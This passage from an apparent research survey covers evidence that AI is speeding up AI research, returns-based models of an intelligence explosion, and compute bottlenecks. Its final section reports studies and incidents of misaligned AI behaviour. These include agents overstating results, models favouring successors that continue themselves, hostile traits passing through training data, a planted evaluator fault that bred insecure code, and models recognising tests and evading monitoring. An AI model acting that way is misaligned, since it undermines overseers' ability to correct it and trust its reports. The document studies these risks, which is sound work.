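The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from the assumption, which any index requires, about how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones. A recent model that solves a few more of the hardest tasks has improved a lot if those tasks are far apart in difficulty, but only a little if they are close together. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives about equally consistent with the data.

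METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the change look larger than it was. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump followed by ordinary progress would probably have lowered it.

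Most of METR's team settled on a doubling. The judgement concerns well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and it relies on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the removed information included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could list the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe it.

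Outsiders therefore have to trust METR more than they would with a normal scientific result. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a British House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions make the work hard to verify but declined to give the committee the full text.

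Comparing Anthropic's public and private documents gives another reason to take the estimate seriously. In August the company stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Whether the figure had reached two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling attributable to AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe they posed was low.

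### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's subjective guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

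A comparison of progress before and after a certain date has no control, which was also the weakness of Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm. The control here would be a second Anthropic with the same staff and chips but no Claude, which nobody can run. The result is some evidence on whether a successor improves faster, but much weaker evidence than a test on an equal budget would give.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's figure leaves out one budget in particular. Training compute produces the final models, whereas research compute runs the experiments that decide how to train them. Once AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing. Tadepalli uses a model in which

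software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if research compute stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much if compute also increases by a factor of 2.5. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is counted.

This is a good objection to the 80 per cent, although its strength depends on how much research compute Anthropic added beyond its earlier trend. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI in one sense caused the purchase, and no measurement will settle how to assign the credit. The larger budget is still a reason not to credit the whole gain to a better improver.

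Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from a doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. If better methods and more training compute each contributed half of the earlier progress, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total pace without faster growth in compute. If labour and research compute matter equally for finding methods, and only labour increases, it must rise ninefold, the square of three. Cotra allows for a smaller role for AI and gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find.

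This is close to the average estimate from Anthropic's staff, who reported in informal polls on the company's messaging system that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's range would be much lower with extra research compute. METR (2026) had already advised Anthropic in May to use larger samples and finer response options in its staff surveys. Staff could be roughly right about their own speed even if the models improve only twice as fast, because progress requires more than researchers' time.

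### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

Controlled tests avoid these problems of attribution by giving people and models the same task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose experiments well, separately from whether they can write code. The model under test receives a research problem, such as selecting data to train a language model, and describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The first model then designs the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

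Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding model and within the same limits but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed

where both times are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, which is like matching in about 17 hours what took the expert 40. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. With only eight tasks the figure is uncertain, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

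The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. A second measure did not speed up at all. It ignores chip time and looks only at how good the final result is, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

(model's score − weak score) ÷ (expert's score − weak score)

This has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models therefore reach an expert's result much sooner than their predecessors did, but the quality of their best results is rising at the same rate as before. The speedup is valuable by itself to a company short of chips, which can use the time saved to run more experiments.

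Jaffe and Sherburn also guarded against the kind of cheating that troubled EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model choosing the experiments saw scores on one dataset, and its final grade came from another. An automatic auditor looked for forbidden shortcuts and found none in the newest models' final submissions. This is reassuring, but the auditor was built on Opus 5.5, and people confirmed the cases it flagged, so they might not have caught what it missed.

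Agents have helped in similar ways in public competitions. In one long-running contest, programmers try to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. Between late 2025 and early 2026, four record times were each credited to an AI agent and a person. One agent improved how a kernel reads memory, another merged several operations into a single kernel, and a third worked on how the training is spread over many chips. METR (2026) judged these contributions "relatively shallow" in April. Teams had built all four agents specifically for machine learning research.

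### Inventing methods and judging results

Models have done much worse when the task was to invent something. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, the research group behind the original capabilities index, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

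Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are hard to use as evidence that they could have invented it. The human standard was also demanding, because people only occasionally find a notable new method, and the comparison leaves out the many researchers who tried something else that year and failed. An average researcher given the same money might not have reached 15 per cent either.

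*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research that has no single score to improve. The two research questions came from unpublished conference submissions, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents used general-purpose scaffolds and did all the engineering themselves. Each agent produced a paper, and the researchers behind the original work reviewed and rejected both.

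Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have favoured their own approach to the question, though they also knew the most about it. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and the agents' logs so that others could check the reviewers' judgement. In the logs, they found agents violating their instructions and the same kinds of failure recurring. An agent can improve a number by making a change and seeing whether the number goes up, but it has no such signal for deciding which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would answer the question, or when to abandon an approach and start again.

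Judging proposals before anyone has tried them seems to be hard for the same reason. Anthropic researchers built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the one experienced researchers preferred. People agree with the labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time, so that is a fairer standard for a model than a perfect score. The best model in the original tests, Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, which is not much better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

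### How the findings fit together

The tests differ partly in their models. Opus 5.5 is newer than either model that Epoch AI first tested, and Kirgis and colleagues published in July. The difference in feedback is more important. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that could be scored quickly and automatically, and somebody had already decided that each was worth solving. Opus 5.5 could be twice as efficient as an expert at working on such a problem and still be poor at finding new problems worth solving.

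Agents can also greatly speed up a company's research without contributing any ideas. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, five of which would improve the next model, but doesn't know which five. If it has time to implement 20, it will find one good idea on average. If agents implement the ideas and the team can try 60, it will find three on average. This triples the team's progress, even though people supplied every idea and judged every result. The researcher who told METR about experiments that people used to skip described much the same effect.

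Chips and people's time to read results limit this arrangement, and the companies report the same bottlenecks. Sixty experiments need three times as many chips as twenty unless each is smaller, and somebody has to read all sixty sets of results. Reading them carefully takes longer if the agents' write-ups overstate what they found, as those in Epoch AI's test did. Choosing experiments better would ease the shortage of chips, so a result like TasteVal's matters even though it leaves the choice of problem to people. Whether such gains would lead to further gains depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

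### What people still decide

By every public account, people still set the direction of research at the leading companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes work increasingly efficient while people keep control of direction, which stops short of a closed loop. METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

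People at the laboratories choose which abilities the next model should have and which tests will measure them. They review code before merging it into the company's codebase, decide how to divide the chips among research projects, and choose which successful changes to combine in the main training run. Choosing which changes to combine is especially hard to hand over to an AI agent. A change that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model or clash with another change, and a full training run costs too much to repeat many times. The agent therefore gets little of the quick feedback it works best with.

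The models increasingly influence these decisions even when they do not make them. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic's staff review, and agents at several companies run experiments and report on them. When a researcher approves a change after reading only an agent's summary, the agent has chosen the evidence for the researcher's decision.

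## Whether the gains would accelerate, 2008 to 2026

The laboratories' figures suggest that AI is speeding up AI research, but that doesn't mean the pace will keep rising. For that, each gain has to bring the next one sooner. People argued about whether this would happen long before there were any gains to measure.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to redesign itself might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in a very short time, which they called "foom", and that a single project could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention giving other inventors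 something to build on.

Both positions fitted the evidence of the time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that each side write down a curve for the returns on reinvested thinking, so that historical evidence could contradict it. The possible evidence included human evolution, chess programs and Moore's Law. Without such curves, Moore's Law, the long exponential growth in computing power, could support either side. Computing power kept doubling, which looks like steady returns, but the industry needed more and more researchers to keep it doubling, which looks like diminishing returns.

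### The returns model

The models of 2025 and 2026 count both the progress and the effort behind it. Most adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 for technology in general. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research a given set of chips can do when running it, and let *R* be the effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(−*β*)

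The constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers working at once only doubles the pace. The exponent *β* allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *β* is 1, the pace halves every time *S* doubles, unless effort rises.

While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. If AI systems did all of it, software twice as good would get twice as much research out of the same chips. *R* would grow in proportion to *S*, and with a new constant *k* the equation becomes

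growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. With *β* = 1, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last at *r* = 1.2, and 23 per cent longer at *r* = 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month, the next nine go as follows.

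| | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2 | 0.57 months | 0.29 months | 5.8 months |
| *r* = 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| *r* = 0.7 | 2.3 months | 6.5 months | 30 months |

These figures assume fixed hardware, so the same chips run the AI researchers and their experiments throughout. At *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight months. Nobody expects that to happen, because something outside the equation has to limit the growth first.

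Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a hypothetical example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling in the number of researchers takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

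The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the sizes of *λ* and *β* determine how sharply. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, so the combination of *β* = 1 and *r* = 1.2, which implies *λ* = 1.2, is convenient but unrealistic. Eth and Davidson set *λ* to 1, so at *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. Even with this slowdown, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year if the first doubling took a month.

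### Compounding gains of 1 per cent

Compounding alone does not produce acceleration. Suppose Google found a gain every month like the 1 per cent saving on Gemini's training. Doubling its training speed would take about 70 such gains, since 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. That would take nearly six years, and the next doubling would take nearly six more.

Now suppose each gain also shortens the wait for the next by 1 per cent. The first 70 gains then take about 51 months, and the next 70 take about 25. This acceleration depends on the generous assumption that a faster training run shortens every step in finding the next gain, including the time people spend choosing a target and writing an evaluator.

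The gains may also shrink. If the first is 1 per cent and each later one is half the size of the one before, they will never add up to more than about 2 per cent. Gains from work on a single kernel are limited in this way. Seventy gains of 1 per cent would need a steady supply of new places to find improvements, and *β* measures how quickly that supply runs down.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, because the same equation describes human effort. Over a period of steady growth,

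*r* = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

where both are continuous rates. Epoch AI has made several such estimates for fields related to AI, and Eth and Davidson relied on them heavily.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | – |
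| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | – |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is evidence for acceleration, but the measurements are crude. The vision estimate uses the number of researchers in the field as its measure of effort. It also tracks the computing needed to train a system, rather than the computing needed to run one, which the model requires. The estimate for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), but they thought the data too weak to settle whether the gains would accelerate.

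Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. Both adjustments are educated guesses, and after the second, the range extends to both sides of the threshold instead of lying mostly above it.

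Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They measured a year of progress at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from both chips and software.

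### Whether experiments need more chips

The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand would spend most of their time waiting for results. If computing power limits research, better software will not help much.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, state the objection precisely. They write effective research effort *F* as a mixture of research compute *K* and labour *L*:

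*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *γ* is the weight on compute and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The case for acceleration depends on it:

- If *σ* is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, and acceleration still requires only that *λ* exceed *β*.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, only labour's share counts, so *λ*(1 − *γ*) must exceed *β*.
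- If *σ* is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on effort, and acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how much compute a company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means compute and researchers replace each other easily. But large models may need large experiments, so they also counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company had the compute to run. This gave −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra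 experiments.

The two results differ because computing got cheaper while a full-sized experiment got more expensive. Neither is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate more, because that estimate treats the number of large experiments a company could run as constant, even if the company shifted chips from training to research.

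Davidson replied to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing in part that even a real bottleneck may allow large gains. If labour and compute have equal weight and *ρ* is −0.2 (a *σ* of about 0.83), unlimited labour raises effort at most 32-fold (2⁵). At a *σ* of 0.5, the limit is only twofold. The limit therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody has measured well. Epoch AI, which takes the bottleneck more seriously, also wrote that it knew of no good estimate.

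Eth and Davidson instead reply that better software reduces the compute experiments need. If a model that once needed a data centre can train on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can experiment on it. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems with time to spare could catch bugs before a run, choose experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early. Claude Opus 5.5 did some of this in the TasteVal tests, though each experiment ran on a single chip.

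The argument that experiments will need less compute is weaker if they have to grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm increases effective compute for research and training equally, so a company can still run only the same number of full-sized experiments. In May 2025, Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

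The value of *r* depends heavily on how research effort is measured. If software efficiency grows at 0.92 a year and effort is measured by staff alone, which grows at 0.86 a year, *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Ho and Whitfill also considered counting compute as two thirds of research effort, which raises the growth rate of effort to about 1.15 and lowers *r* to 0.80. That assumes better software reduces the compute that experiments need at the same rate as it multiplies researchers. If experiments need as much compute as before, only the third of effort that comes from labour can grow, and *r* falls to about 0.26.

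Whitfill later suggested that *σ* itself might change. If it starts above 1 and then falls below 1, progress could accelerate for a time and then fizzle. Early data could therefore look promising even if the eventual outcome is disappointing.

A shortage of chips matters less if AI also helps to produce them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design or chip production. Software and chip design together might sustain acceleration even if software alone could not. But new chips take longer to arrive than new models, and new factories take longer still, so the two hardware loops would be slower.

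### Delays and evaluators

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model arrives only when its training run ends. At *r* = 1.2, the tenth doubling in the table takes about nine days, while the main training run for a leading model can take several months.

Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to finish sooner and a factor of ten to train a larger model. Doing this repeatedly could make each run shorter than the last.

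*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that much depends on this reply. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time. If the first generation takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit within eight months. But if no generation can take less than a month, there can be at most twelve a year, and growth without limit in a finite time is impossible, however large each improvement is.

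Growth could still speed up for a while. Ord considers it plausible that AI would shorten the loop to some minimum length, after which progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate and finally level off. The loops with the largest potential gains are slow. Rewriting a scaffold takes very little time, but Ord expects the gains from it to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

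Finding good evaluators is a separate difficulty. Small gains are hard to detect, as explained in the plateau argument about self-editing agents, and halving a gain roughly quadruples the test cases needed to detect it. Each case uses computing time, which worsens the shortage of chips.

Ord also notes that performance may level off on tasks without a reliable automatic test. Software efficiency could then keep improving without making AI systems better at tasks such as choosing a research direction. The returns model does not capture this because it measures all research with one number.

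### What the data of 2026 changed

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) splits that number into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

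Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 above, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 per cent chance of an explosion. The model also omits the compute used for experiments, which leaves the main objection unresolved.

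METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. In January 2026, METR updated its measurements and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Tadepalli attributes about 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to computing power.

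Turning the horizon into a share of research work is much less certain. It requires knowing how much of that work consists of long tasks, and the estimate is based on the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. Those ratings would be far more useful here, but Anthropic has so far published only totals.

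Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and the data on it are worse. Tadepalli combines four estimates, three of which put the improvement at roughly 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The most relevant of these tracks the cost of running openly available models at a fixed score, but it covers less than two years and excludes the leading laboratories' own models.

The fourth estimate, only about 9 per cent a year, comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. Nearly all the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that depended on scale. If only the remainder would continue on fixed hardware, *r* would be about 0.1 and the gains would not accelerate. That is probably too pessimistic, since a large but fixed stock of chips could still support innovations that nobody has found yet. Still, the study's result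 is a good reason not to extrapolate from years in which the stock kept growing.

According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. The companies presumably have much better figures for their own models.

In July, METR (2026) described *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists. They regard the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also list data they would like the laboratories to release.

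METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but this one rise does not show whether the faster pace will lead to another. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because returns can change later.

An experiment could still measure the most disputed parameter directly. A laboratory could give similar teams the same AI researchers but different amounts of compute, and compare how much each team improved a model. It could then repeat the test with larger models to see whether the need for compute grows with scale. This would be expensive, but it would cost much less than a leading training run. Ord also suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times, which they already know.

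## Dangers when AI systems train their successors, 2023 to 2026

Some dangers of recursive self-improvement arise only if the gains accelerate, but others could arise at any pace. A model that helps to train its successor could pass on a flaw or a goal even if each generation took years. The arguments that this could end in catastrophe involve several steps, and the evidence is generally better for the early steps than for the last one, in which an AI system, or somebody using it, does enormous damage.

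### Abilities that arrive before the safeguards

The argument from speed is that if AI makes AI research faster, dangerous abilities would arrive sooner, while testing, security and law would take as long as before. Eventually a developer would have a system that could do serious harm before anyone knew how to contain it, and the system would escape control or somebody would misuse it.

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled supports the first step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds evidence of dangerous abilities. It rates the model "Critical", the company's top level, for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

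Safeguards have sometimes lagged behind models' abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during an internal test. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, while it tightened its controls. It is unclear how much AI-led research contributed to the model's abilities, so the incident is not evidence that such research leads to dangerous models.

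In November, California nonprofits sued five groups of developers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The nonprofits want a court to bar more capable systems and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

Suppose a thorough safety test takes eight weeks and a new generation of models takes 20 weeks to develop. The test results then arrive before the next generation is finished. But if AI cuts development time to four weeks, the tested model will already be two generations old when the results arrive. AI could speed up testing too, but people would then have to trust the AI that did the testing.

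A developer can also wait for the results, so speed is dangerous mainly when the developer has a reason not to wait, such as competition. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

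### Traits hidden in training data

A successor could also inherit its predecessor's flaws through training data. Developers can filter out openly harmful text, but a trait may pass through data that seem unrelated to it.

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a preference through training data that doesn't mention it. They told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained more than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

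In a more worrying version, the teacher had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and students of ordinary teachers gave them less than 1 per cent of the time.

The explanation lies in the weights. Let *δ* be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* describe how the original model's outputs on some input respond to changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about *Jδ*. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the learning rate. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction depends on

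*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The proof does not show that any particular trait will transfer, and it requires both models to start from the same weights.

In the experiments too, transmission mostly failed between different base models, although it worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights. A successor trained from scratch should therefore be fairly safe from this effect, while a new version built on an existing base model would be more exposed. The students also trained only on the teacher's output, which is far from normal practice.

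A trait would fade over generations if each successor inherited only part of it. If each inherited half, an eighth would remain after three generations. The trait would last only if something renewed it, such as an evaluator that rewarded it or a model that favored successors like itself.

### Whether a model builds its successor as itself

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho tested whether a model's treatment of its successor depends on what it takes "I" to mean. They trained versions of five openly available models on 1,200 short exchanges about identity. Different versions learned that "I" meant their exact weights, the running process, the whole family of models, their objective or their preferences. A separate AI model checked that the exchanges expressed no wishes or intentions.

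Each version was then told that it had built a more capable successor for its operator and was about to retire. It could train the successor as a continuation of itself, as an independent model subordinate to the old one, or as an independent model that follows the operator.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Continuation | Subordinate to the old model | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
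| Nothing (original models) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| The model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its objective | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A new model can belong to the same family as its predecessor, or share its objective or preferences, but it cannot have the same weights or be the same process. The pattern therefore fits Hao and Ho's explanation that these models favour a successor they can regard as themselves.

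In another scenario, the models could change the mix of identity lessons in the successor's training data. In 67 to 88 per cent of responses, the trained versions increased the share of lessons that taught their own idea of "I". The original models also changed the mix two thirds of the time, so the identity training mostly affected the direction of the change.

When the original models had to decide whether a successor would keep their preferences, they kept them in 98 per cent of responses. This may be harmless, since an operator who is happy with the current model may also want its successor to keep those preferences. It would be dangerous if the preferences were subtly wrong, because the model would help preserve the mistake.

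The models made all of these choices from a list in an imagined situation. They had no tools and did not train anything, and each version came from a single training run on a small dataset. The original models are the closest to those people use, and they nearly always chose to leave the successor under the operator's control. The study is good evidence that ideas about identity can change a model's stated choices, but weak evidence about what a working research agent would do.

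### Errors that selection carries forward

A flawed evaluator can do harm even if the model has no aims. Some changes score well because of an error in the measure, and the developer keeps them. The successor inherits these changes and may then help write or grade the next round of tests.

Selection makes such errors worse. Suppose a developer scores 100 possible changes, and errors cause as much of the variation in scores as real differences in quality do. On average, half of the winner's apparent advantage will be error. Repeating the test will expose errors due to chance, but a change that exploits a lasting fault in the test will pass every time.

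Agents that rewrite their own code have already exploited faults of this kind, and a later experiment showed that the damage can pass to successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in a benchmark for hyperagents. The tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of evolution on a clean benchmark.

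This is probably the best evidence for inheritance, because the agents wrote working code instead of stating a preference. It also suggests that correcting a faulty evaluator may not remove what it had already allowed. However, the researchers introduced the fault on purpose, and the successors had new scaffolds rather than new weights.

The same thing could happen with tests of a model's honesty or obedience. If developers keep whichever version behaves best in these tests, they may partly be selecting for models that recognise tests. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not show that GPT-6 Astra is reliable across settings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading monitoring in some of them.

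GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with significant supervision from other models, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An error shared by the supervising models could pass to the model they help train, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

### One developer far ahead

If progress accelerates, a small lead can become a large one. Suppose two developers follow the accelerating path described earlier, with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a month. One starts a month before the other, so its software is twice as good when the follower starts. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the follower has completed seven, so the leader's software is eight times as good. If every doubling took a month, the leader's software would still be only twice as good.

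A company or government with such a lead might gain economic or military power that nobody else could check. It could abuse that power, and its mistakes would be harder for others to correct. This chain has the least evidence behind it. METR estimated a larger recent speed-up for Anthropic alone than with other developers' models included, but differences in how the models score on benchmarks might explain the gap.

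Rivals can also catch up by copying, for example by training on the outputs of another company's model. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2. But a company that keeps its best model for its own research gives rivals no outputs to train on, so its lead could grow without outsiders seeing it.

### Doubts and replies

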